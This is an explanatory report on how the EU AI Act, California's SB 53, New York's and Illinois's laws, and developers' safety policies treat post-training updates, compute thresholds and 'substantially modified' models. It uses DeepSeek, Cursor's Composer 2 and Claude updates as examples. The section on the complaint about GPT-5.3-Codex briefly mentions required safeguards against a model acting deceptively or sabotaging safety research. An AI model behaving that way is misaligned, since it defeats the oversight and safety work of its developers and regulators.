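Epoch AI estimates that developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training until around September 2024, when new reasoning methods made more post-training worthwhile. In its example, a developer spends $200 million on pretraining a model and $2 million on ordinary post-training. With reasoning methods, the same $2 million could produce similar performance from a base model that cost $20 million to pretrain. Post-training's share of the total would rise from about 1% to about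 9%, even though spending on it stayed the same.

Epoch AI used this reasoning to explain why GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which would make it the first GPT generation to use less than the one before it. The estimate covers only the final training run. GPT-5 probably took more compute if experiments are included, since OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's projections from press reports.

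In September 2025, Epoch AI expected the decline to be temporary. It cited an estimate that developers could increase the compute used for this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, a stage that starts at 1% of pretraining compute reaches 10% after four months and 100% after eight, so further growth would require a larger total budget. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5.

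Figures for particular models vary widely:

| Model | Training counted | FLOP | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | Reinforcement learning | About 4 × 10¹⁹ | Under 0.01% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning | At most about 6 × 10²² | At most about 2% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (NVIDIA) | Reinforcement learning | About 1.5 × 10²³ | About 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Continued pretraining | About 1.9 × 10²³ | Nearly 6% |
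| DeepSeek-V3.2 | All post-training | Not given | Over 10%, according to DeepSeek |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | Reinforcement learning | Not given | About 100%, according to xAI |

The Phi and Nemotron figures are Epoch AI's estimates. The Nemotron estimate is based on 140,000 chip-hours and assumes that the chips ran at 30% of their top speed, so it may be much too high if they ran as inefficiently as DeepSeek's. The V3.1 figure comes from applying the 6-FLOP rule to the 839 billion extra tokens that DeepSeek disclosed.

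The last two rows are the best evidence that the share has grown, but they are the least precise. DeepSeek stated in its late-2025 paper on V3.2 that its post-training budget exceeded 10% of the cost of pretraining. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it said the reinforcement learning was at pretraining scale. Neither company gave a total in FLOP. If xAI meant that reinforcement learning took as much chip time as pretraining, and its chips lost as much efficiency as R1-Zero's seem to have, the reinforcement learning used only about 5% as many operations as pretraining. xAI may well have narrowed that gap, but its claim doesn't show by how much.

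### What a compute count would register

V3's pretraining used about a third of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. If a regulator added the compute from every update to that of pretraining, DeepSeek could do more than 100 reinforcement-learning runs the size of R1-Zero's before the total crossed the threshold, even if every answer in those runs were the maximum length. The total would cross the threshold at the twenty-first update if each used 10% as much compute as pretraining, and at the third if each used as much as pretraining.

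Capability could grow much faster than recorded compute. Epoch AI had too little data to estimate a compute-equivalent gain for R1. If the gain was about tenfold, as for o1, then R1 would perform on suitable tests like a model with 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pretraining, three times the threshold, while its recorded total would still be about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Davidson and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that authorities who monitor large clusters of chips might find the big pretraining runs but miss cheap enhancements, which many more people can afford.

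Updates that use a lot of compute count toward a compute total whether or not they improve the model much. For example, training on long documents lowered Olmo 3's mathematics score, but that training would still be added to the total.

The total also depends on whose computation is counted. Phi-4-reasoning needed so little reinforcement learning partly because Microsoft had first fine-tuned it on solutions from OpenAI's o3-mini, and NVIDIA used solutions from R1 for Nemotron. Generating those solutions took compute, and so did training the models that wrote them. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), DeepSeek's researchers told their paper's referees that R1 did not learn by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples. But Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some web pages in V3's pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI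 models, and nobody could trace how much compute went into those answers.

### What outsiders don't know about closed models

To repeat the R1 calculation for a GPT or Claude update, an outsider would need to know the number of active parameters, training steps and answers per step, and the average length of an answer. OpenAI and Anthropic don't normally publish these figures. The mistaken estimate for R1 shows how much one missing figure can matter, even when a developer discloses most of the others.

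OpenAI has given one relative figure, in a chart at the launch of o3 that showed the model had used ten times as much training compute as o1. The chart gave no absolute amount for either model, and the presenters did not explain what it counted. Epoch AI thinks it counted only reasoning training, because the earliest version of o1 on the chart used about one ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scored around 25% on AIME, a score very unlikely for a model with so little total training.

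Amodei wrote in January 2025 that spending on the reinforcement-learning stage was still small at every company, and that companies were working to raise it to hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. He gave no figure for any Claude release. When a closed model improves under the same name, its users can't tell whether the update used 0.1% or 50% of the original training compute.

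## How does the EU AI Act treat an updated model?

The EU's AI Act treats a model as the same model after its developer retrains it, however much it improves. If the model is already in the Act's strictest class, the developer must keep assessing its risks. If it is below that class, an update usually moves it up only by adding enough training compute, and most updates add very little. A company that retrains someone else's model faces a separate test, also based on compute.

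### How a model enters the strictest class

Under the EU AI Act, a model's "provider" is the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have extra duties because those models may pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society.

Under Article 51, a model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has them. The European Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The criteria, listed in Annex XIII, include the model's size, benchmark results and number of users.

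Under Article 52, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that it will. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets these rules, although only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. The Commission expects providers to estimate a model's total compute before the large pretraining run begins. Providers that expect to stay below the threshold must keep monitoring the model's compute throughout its life.

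Article 55 contains the extra duties, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* lists as evaluating the model (including by adversarial testing), assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, and protecting the model and its hardware against attack.

A provider can argue in its notification that the model doesn't belong in the class. It has to supply evidence, such as benchmark results, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't rely on safeguards, because the Commission reasons that a model still poses risks even when they are well controlled. A provider whose model the Commission designated under Annex XIII can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

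A successful challenge helps the Commission notice later improvements to the model. If the Commission accepts that a model is too weak for the systemic-risk class, the provider must notify it again when the facts behind that decision change substantially. An update that doubled the benchmark scores in the provider's argument would probably count. The provider of a model that never reached 10²⁵ FLOP has no such duty and could release the same update without notifying anyone.

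### A capability gain that nobody has to report

In principle, the Act's strictest class includes a model that becomes one of the most advanced through an update that uses little compute. A model belongs in that class from the moment it acquires high-impact capabilities, and exceeding the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute only creates a presumption that it has them.

The duty to notify is narrower. The Commission explains in a footnote that only two events trigger notification, unless it adopts further rules on measuring capability. The first is crossing 10²⁵ FLOP, and the second is another company making a sufficiently large modification to a model that already has high-impact capabilities.

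Pretraining DeepSeek's V3 used about a third of the threshold amount of compute, and its reasoning training added at most about 2% to that. If such an update had brought the model level with the best in the world while these rules applied, DeepSeek would have owed the Article 55 duties straight away but wouldn't have had to tell the Commission. The Commission would have had to notice the improvement itself or hear about it from the scientific panel.

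The standard also changes over time, because the Commission compares a model with the most advanced models at the time of notification, not with a fixed level of capability. A benchmark score that would have put a model in the strictest class in 2025 might not do so in 2026.

### One pretraining run, one model

The Commission treats a model's lifecycle as starting with the large pretraining run. It says that any later development by the same provider, before or after release, "forms part of the same model's lifecycle rather than giving rise to new models".

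By this definition, the June and October 2024 snapshots of Claude 3.5 Sonnet are one model if, as seems likely, they share a base. DeepSeek's V3, V3-0324, R1 and R1-0528 are also one model, although their test scores differ widely. A new base sold under an old name would be a new model. These releases predate the Act's rules for general-purpose models, which took effect on 2 August 2025, but the same definition applies to later releases.

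Mid-training is harder to classify. The Commission defines the large pretraining run as the one that builds a model's general capabilities, but it does not say how much continued pretraining would count as a second one. DeepSeek's extra training for V3.1, nearly 6% of the original training, would presumably count as later development. A developer that doubled the original training would have a weaker case for calling the result the same model.

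The European Commission had considered a different approach three months earlier. Its draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), distinguished "distinct models" from "model versions". Under it, a provider could create a distinct model by retraining its own model heavily enough.

| Change to the model | April 2025 draft | July 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
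| Same provider, new large pretraining run | Distinct model | New model |
| Same provider, heavy retraining | Distinct model above about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP for general duties, or 3 × 10²⁴ for systemic-risk duties | Same model |
| Same provider, light retraining | New version of the same model | Same model |
| Another company retrains it | New provider above the same two amounts | New provider above a third of the original's training compute |
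| Another company's retraining takes the combined total past 10²⁵ FLOP | New provider of a systemic-risk model | No separate rule |

Training R1-Zero from V3 took about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP if answers averaged 4,000 tokens, and at most ten times that. Under the draft guidelines, R1-Zero would have counted as a distinct model from V3 and needed its own documentation, but the added compute was far too small to require a separate risk assessment. Under the final guidelines, DeepSeek would only have to keep one set of documentation up to date.

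The final version has a safety advantage because a provider can't avoid reassessing an update by calling it a minor version. Providers must assess risk throughout the model's lifecycle, and more thoroughly at regular intervals and before key decisions. But the Commission also dropped a fixed threshold above which a large update would have needed a new assessment.

The broad definition of a model may also delay compliance. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Commission applies this deadline to such models throughout their lifecycle. GPT-5 came out a few days after the cut-off. If OpenAI built it on GPT-4o's base, which is possible but unproven, the company could argue that GPT-5 counts as an older model and has until 2027. According to *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, a different company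 that significantly changed an old model after the cut-off would get no such delay.

### What goes into the total

To determine whether a model's training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, a provider should generally count all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes compute for pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data that isn't public. If a provider generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100. The same principle would cover answers the model generates during reinforcement learning.

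The Commission lets providers leave out several things:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly available
- testing the model
- research and failed experiments that only taught the staff something
- training the "teacher" model used in distillation
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers in reinforcement learning

The fourth exclusion can leave a lot of compute uncounted. A provider that fine-tunes a small model on a large model's answers counts the compute used to generate those answers, if they aren't public, but not the compute used to train the large model.

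Providers report training compute to two significant figures, and their estimate is allowed to be off by up to 30%. The compute used for V3's reasoning training is much smaller than that margin.

The Act leaves some doubt about whether training after release counts toward a model's compute total. Recital 111 describes the total as covering work to improve a model "prior to deployment", so a provider could argue that later updates don't count. The Commission evidently disagrees, since it tells providers to monitor their compute throughout the lifecycle. The Commission doesn't explain how to count compute for a base model with several branches, such as V3-0324 and R1. Counting only the training that shaped each branch gives two totals, while treating the whole family as one model suggests a single, larger total.

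### What developers must do after release

For models already in the strictest class, the continuing duties matter more than the compute total. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives most of the detail on these duties. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a provider can follow it to show that it complies with the Act.

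Signatories run quick tests, such as automated benchmarks, at "trigger points" throughout a model's life. Each developer chooses and must justify its own trigger points, which can depend on time, training compute, the stage of development, who has access, or how much computation the model uses when answering. If the tests, monitoring of the released model, or reports of serious incidents raise concerns, the developer must assess the model more thoroughly.

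In a full assessment, the developer identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one, decides whether they are acceptable, and adds safeguards if they aren't. It must do this before the model's first release and again whenever certain conditions in Measure 7.6 of the Code apply. It can reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate.

Measure 7.6 covers updates to the model report, the document in which a developer explains to the EU's AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models) why a model's risks are acceptable. The developer must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe this explanation no longer holds. One example in the Code is a material change in capabilities caused by further post-training. If the developer makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model. For its most capable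 models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months unless, for example, the model's capabilities haven't changed.

This trigger depends on what the model can do, so it could apply to an update that took almost no compute. DeepSeek's July 2026 retraining of V4-Flash almost doubled the model's cybersecurity score. If a signatory got a similar result on a model in the strictest class, it would struggle to argue that the change was immaterial.

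But the Code doesn't define "material" with a number, and the developer is the first to judge whether a change is material. This can be hard to judge. The joint government test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, had too few apprentice-level hacking challenges to show whether the update had helped. A developer could honestly report no material change from such a result, even if it had chosen a small test on purpose.

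Signatories also review their whole safety framework, the document that describes how they manage these risks, every 12 months. They review it sooner if they have reasonable grounds to believe it is no longer adequate. Samwald and colleagues list a material change in the capabilities of a signatory's model as a possible reason for an early review.

The Code has lighter requirements for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. Their developers don't have to publish summaries of their model reports, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. They may also skip independent outside testing if the earlier model has been shown to comply with the Code, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Similar benchmark results are part of the test for this exemption, so it suits an update that fixes bugs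 or changes a model's tone but would be hard to claim for one that greatly improves the model's hacking ability.

### When another company does the retraining

A company that retrains someone else's model (a "downstream modifier") becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

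If the modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP if it isn't. (The Commission normally considers a model general-purpose above 10²³ FLOP.) A modifier that becomes the provider of a model without systemic risk has to document only its own changes and training data. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the new provider has to notify the Commission and take on all the Article 55 duties.

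One objection to the one-third threshold is that a small amount of training can change a model a great deal. If another company had downloaded V3 and trained R1-Zero from it, the company would have greatly improved the model's mathematics without coming near the threshold. Reaching the threshold by continuing V3's pretraining would have taken nearly 5 trillion more tokens. Most of the fine-tuning that Davidson and colleagues surveyed would also have fallen far short of it.

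The Commission limits its rule to large modifications because it doesn't want every company that adapts a model to take on a provider's paperwork, and because EU product law generally treats a changed product as new only after a major overhaul. It expects a modification above the one-third compute threshold to change the model significantly and use a lot of new data, which makes the documentation and copyright duties relevant. It also argues that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification would affect systemic risk.

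The Commission chose a relative threshold because training a larger network on the same data takes more compute, so a fixed amount would give a modest change to a large model more weight than a bigger change to a small one. This is a good argument for using a fraction, but not for choosing a third in particular, and the Commission cites no experiments that compare compute with changes in capability. It accepts that few modifications may meet the test at present, calls the rule "primarily forward-looking", and says it may change its approach.

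The argument about foreseeability implies that the original provider should plan for small modifications and the modifier is responsible for large ones. This makes sense when the original model is in the strictest class, because its provider has to assess systemic risk. If the original model is below that class, perhaps nobody has assessed that risk.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another company adds 2 × 10²⁴. The total, 1.1 × 10²⁵, is above the systemic-risk threshold. If the original developer had done the extra training, it would have had to notify the Commission. The other company added only 22% of the original compute, so under the indicative test it isn't a provider. The Commission's draft would have covered this case by adding the two amounts, because the original model would not have gone through a systemic-risk assessment.

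The final guidelines give the European Commission some room to act on a small but powerful modification, because the underlying test is whether the model changed significantly, and one third of the original model's training compute is only an indication of that. But the Commission tells companies in its FAQ that they become providers "specifically when" they use more than one third. A company that relied on that answer would have reason to complain if the Commission later applied a stricter test.

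### Composer 2

In April 2025, no publicly available modification met the draft thresholds, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Less than a year later, Cursor, the American maker of an AI programming tool, released a model that seems to pass the final test easily.

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) states that Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. Cursor continued pretraining the model on mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Willison (2026) quotes a post from Moonshot's Kimi account confirming that K2.5 is the foundation of Composer 2 and that Cursor uses it under an authorised commercial partnership.

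The amount of added compute is less certain. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that Cursor's Lee Robinson said about a quarter of the pretraining came from the base model. Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery* gives the same share but applies it to all the training compute. Either way, Cursor added at least three times as much compute as Moonshot had used. That is nine times the one-third threshold, so Composer 2 would exceed it even if Robinson's figure were far off.

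So Cursor is probably the provider of a new model, assuming it offers Composer 2 in the EU. VentureBeat's *Cursor's new coding model Composer 2 is here* found no sign that the model was available outside Cursor's own product. Offering it only there wouldn't exempt Cursor, because the Commission also treats a model as placed on the market when its provider builds it into a product sold in the EU.

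Cursor might have a better argument that Composer 2 is too specialised to be a general-purpose model, but the Commission's final guidelines support this less than its draft did. The draft gave a model trained only on code as an example of one that might fall outside the rules. The final guidelines dropped the example and specify that "text" includes code. Composer 2 also started from a general model, and Cursor says it answers questions, writes plans and searches the web in addition to programming.

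Composer 2 may even belong in the strictest class. A provider that starts from existing weights has to count the compute used to train them. If Moonshot's share was a quarter, the total exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP if Moonshot used more than 2.5 × 10²⁴. With 32 billion active parameters and 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that is about 13 trillion tokens. DeepSeek trained V3, which has a similar number of active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens, so Moonshot could easily have used that many. The result depends on Robinson's rough figure, and Cursor could still argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities.

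Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May 2026. According to *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026), it used the same Kimi checkpoint as Composer 2, and 85% of the total compute was Cursor's own. The guidelines don't settle whether Composer 2 and 2.5 are one model or two. Both models share a large pretraining run, but Moonshot carried it out, and the rule that treats later development as part of the same model covers only work by or for the original provider.

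Cursor's launch post for Composer 2 didn't mention Kimi. Particle.news reports that the connection became public after a developer found an internal name for the model in a response from Cursor's service. A Cursor co-founder then acknowledged the omission. A regulator can't apply the one-third rule without knowing which model a company started from.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission has been able to decide which models belong in the strictest class since August 2025. It gained the power to enforce providers' duties on 2 August 2026. It can request information, evaluate a model itself, require a provider to reduce risks or withdraw the model, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In May 2026, the web page for its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which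 interpret these duties, still offered the July 2025 text.

For companies that signed the Code, the Commission plans to focus on whether they follow it. Other companies have to show in some other way that they comply, and may receive more requests for information, including about how they modified a model during its lifecycle. Businesses that build products on a model can complain to the AI Office if they think its provider has broken the rules.

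The Commission can request information from OpenAI or Anthropic on which releases share a pretraining run, how much compute each update used and how the model performed in the company's tests before and after. The answers could resolve much of the uncertainty about closed models, but the public may never see them because the Commission has to protect trade secrets.

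## How do US state laws treat an updated model?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The act counts compute from later retraining toward a model's total, so updates can bring a model under the law. The developer of a covered model must publish a new report when it releases a "substantially modified version". The act doesn't define that phrase and leaves large developers to set their own criteria for what qualifies. New York and Illinois have since passed laws with much the same design.

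### Crossing the threshold by retraining

The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), applies to "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. Training after release therefore counts toward the threshold, whereas the EU's AI Act leaves this somewhat unclear.

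Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, and each update uses another 1% of that amount. After eleven updates the total is 9.99 × 10²⁵, and the twelfth takes it over the threshold. If each update used 10%, the second would cross it.

This assumes that each update continues from the previous snapshot. A developer can instead go back to the base model each time and repeat the post-training with better methods. On the most natural reading of the act, each snapshot's total would then be the pretraining plus one round of post-training, or about 9.1 × 10²⁵ operations in the 1% case, so the model could improve for years without crossing the threshold.

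Models that start far below the threshold will stay there. Pretraining DeepSeek's V3 took about 3% of the threshold, and reasoning training like R1-Zero's adds very little to that. V4-Flash was probably below the threshold too. Pretraining on 32 trillion tokens would have taken about 5.5 × 10²⁵ operations even if the model used all 284 billion of its parameters for every token. So the retraining that almost doubled V4-Flash's cybersecurity score in July 2026 probably created no duty under California's law.

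The act is less detailed than the EU's guidelines about what counts toward the total. It doesn't specify whether to include generating synthetic data or generating answers that the developer throws away. It also doesn't require developers to tell the state when a model crosses the threshold, whereas the EU requires them to tell the European Commission.

### Who decides what "substantially modified" means?

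A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The basic report includes details such as the release date, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large frontier developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million including affiliates, must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A model card, also called a system card, can serve as the report.

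Each large developer must also publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The framework must explain how the developer decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report, so in practice the developer both chooses and applies the test. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill takes a "very light-touch" approach overall and prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures.

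Tests based on capability and on safety level both seem to be defensible readings of "substantially modified", but they can lead to different outcomes. If the law had applied to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's October 2024 upgrade, a capability test would probably have required a report, because Anthropic found the new snapshot stronger in all three risk areas it examined, while a safety-level test would not have, because the model stayed at ASL-2.

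A frontier developer with too little revenue to count as large must also report substantial modifications, but it doesn't have to write a framework, so it may have no written test for which modifications are substantial. The act's civil penalties apply only to large developers.

The act provides no easy way to settle the meaning of "substantially modified" later. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the required review doesn't include "substantially modified". The act authorises regulations only on incident reporting. Unless the legislature amends the act, an authoritative definition would most likely come from a court, in a case brought by the state's Attorney General.

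OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as both the company's framework under California's law and its public summary for the EU's Code of Practice. It provides for a new model report if, for example, further post-training materially changes a model's capabilities, but only for models subject to the EU AI Act. It gives no test for when a model is "substantially modified" under California's law. This gap may matter little while OpenAI sells the same models in both places, but California's law requires a developer to describe how it decides whether a model has been substantially modified, and the Attorney General could argue that the framework lacks this description.

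Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with California's SB 53 and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary commitment. Its proposal for a federal law would have developers update their system cards when models are "substantially modified", a phrase that SB 53 uses but does not define.

### Reports on updates, before and after the law

Before SB 53, no Californian rule on frontier models required developers to publish a safety report for an update. Fortune reported that OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, saying it was "not a frontier model". GPT-4.1 probably shared a base model with GPT-4o but scored much higher in science and mathematics. At about the same time, Google said it would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family". An AI governance expert objected that fine-tuned versions can behave very differently from the model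 they came from.

OpenAI published a report for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model it released in February 2026 that plausibly shares a base with GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) describes the model as combining GPT-5.2-Codex's programming performance with GPT-5.2's reasoning and professional knowledge. The card doesn't show whether OpenAI considered it a new model or a substantially modified one under the law, which requires the same report for both.

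Updates released under an unchanged name, such as the one to GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026, are harder to check. SB 53 doesn't require a developer to announce or explain a decision that an update is too small to report. An outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the model is below the compute threshold, the developer judged the change insubstantial, or the developer broke the law.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

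The first public dispute over an update under SB 53 concerned a different duty, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had not done so. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported both sides' positions five days after the release.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to classify dangerous capabilities. According to the Midas Project, that classification required OpenAI to add safeguards against misalignment, such as a model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. The group said OpenAI didn't appear to have added them before the release.

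OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had stated this interpretation in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI's tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, but the company acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on proxies.

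The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for autonomous work. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguous wording before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and found no ambiguity.

California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, so the "millions of dollars" that Nolan mentions would require more than one violation. On 10 February 2026, the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

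The act doesn't hold a developer liable for a misleading statement about its compliance if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. It has no matching exception for failing to follow the framework itself, so an honest misreading in a case like this might still be a violation, although the size of the penalty depends on the violation's severity.

Whatever its merits, the case shows a strength in how California's law is designed. The Preparedness Framework classifies a model by what it can do, so an update that uses little compute could still raise the model's risk category and trigger new duties that the state can enforce. The weakness is that the developer writes those duties and is the first to interpret them.

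### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally used a different definition from California's, covering models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and compute costing over $100 million, as well as models distilled from a frontier model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) compared the two laws and listed fine-tuning as part of the compute total only for California.

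An amendment removed that difference by dropping the cost threshold and the distillation rule and adopting California's cumulative wording almost verbatim, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

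Removing the distillation rule matters for updates because distillation can greatly improve a small model with little compute. The original definition would have covered a small model because it was distilled from a frontier model, but the amended one covers it only if its own training exceeds 10²⁶ operations.

New York treats updates as California does. Its amended law, as published by the New York State Senate, requires a transparency report for a substantially modified version of a model and leaves developers to define in their own frameworks what counts as a substantial modification. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new state office and renew it when its contents materially change. The statement covers the company's identity, addresses, owners and contacts, so a more capable version of a model wouldn't normally require a renewal.

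Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 7 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the law as substantially modelled on the other two, so it probably uses the same cumulative compute count. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the law doesn't define "substantial".

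The main difference is that large developers in Illinois must also have an independent audit every year. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits and the duty to have a framework begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The annual audit is required whether or not the developer decides that an update was substantial. If auditors can examine those decisions, they could ask why an update had no report, though possibly many months after its release, when customers could already be using a later snapshot.

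### Two earlier designs

SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, set numerical thresholds for when a fine-tuned model would count as a new covered model. The bill would have covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million. Fine-tuning a covered model would have produced a new one only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Below either threshold, the result would have been a "derivative" of the original model, and the original developer's duty to guard against severe harm would have extended to it.

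SB 1047 set its fine-tuning threshold at a fixed 3×10²⁵ operations. That was 30% of the original compute for a model trained with exactly 10²⁶ operations, close to the one-third that the EU uses for modifications by other companies, but it would have been only 3% for a model trained with 10²⁷. The threshold was still high for most updates of the kind that produced R1-Zero. Even by the highest estimate, R1-Zero's training would have needed nearly 500 times as much compute to reach it.

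SB 1047 was clearer than SB 53 about who was responsible when another company did the retraining. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to pass the threshold. A company that downloads a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and adds 10²⁴ of its own would probably not qualify, because it used only the smaller amount itself. This reading is less certain because the provision on counting compute includes the original training run and doesn't specify who must have done it.

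SB 53 also left out several of the earlier bill's stricter requirements, including annual third-party audits and safety procedures before training, as the law firm ZwillGen notes. Illinois has now adopted the audit requirement.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025, also used 10²⁶ operations as its main interim threshold. Companies developing models above it had to give the federal government ongoing information, including their training plans and safety test results. The order had no separate rule for updates and didn't specify whether later training counted toward the total. But because the duty to report was continuing, the government could still have received test results for an updated model without anyone first deciding whether the change was substantial. The state laws rely mainly on public reports instead, though California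 also requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of risks from using models internally, normally every three months.

### Federal pre-emption

Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute by itself. President Trump issued an order aimed at limiting state AI regulation shortly before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. New York still amended its law in March 2026, and Illinois passed its own in July. That month, Davis Wright Tremaine described the three state laws as a de facto national standard, since frontier model developers will operate in those states as well as nationwide.

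SB 53 states that it doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it. It also lets California accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's own rule, if the federal rule is at least as strict. That option doesn't cover transparency reports, so a developer using it would still have to publish one for a substantially modified model.

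## When do developers' own policies require a new risk assessment?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a policy for managing the most severe risks from their models. Early versions of all three had numerical triggers for retesting a model, such as a fourfold increase in "effective compute" or three months of fine-tuning. All three companies later dropped them. Anthropic now reports on its models every three to six months, but whether a particular update gets its own assessment depends mostly on the developer's judgement.

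The numerical triggers could also miss improvements. Anthropic's October 2024 upgrade of Claude 3.5 Sonnet set off neither of the company's two triggers, although the model had become more capable in every risk area Anthropic tested.

### Anthropic's two triggers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), in the version that took effect on 15 October, called for a quick preliminary assessment of new and existing models. A model needed a full assessment if it was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one. Either of two conditions met that standard:

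- The model did better on automated tests in risk-relevant areas, by an amount "defined as 4x or more in Effective Compute".
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated.

The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could also order a full assessment. Otherwise, no further testing was necessary.

Effective compute, like the compute-equivalent gain, expresses an improvement as extra training compute. But a footnote defines it by the performance of a pretrained model, and Anthropic planned to track it during pretraining. A post-training update does not change the pretrained model, so on a strict reading it could never activate the first trigger. Only the six-month trigger would then apply to such updates. Anthropic measured that trigger in calendar time because it had no metric for the effect of fine-tuning.

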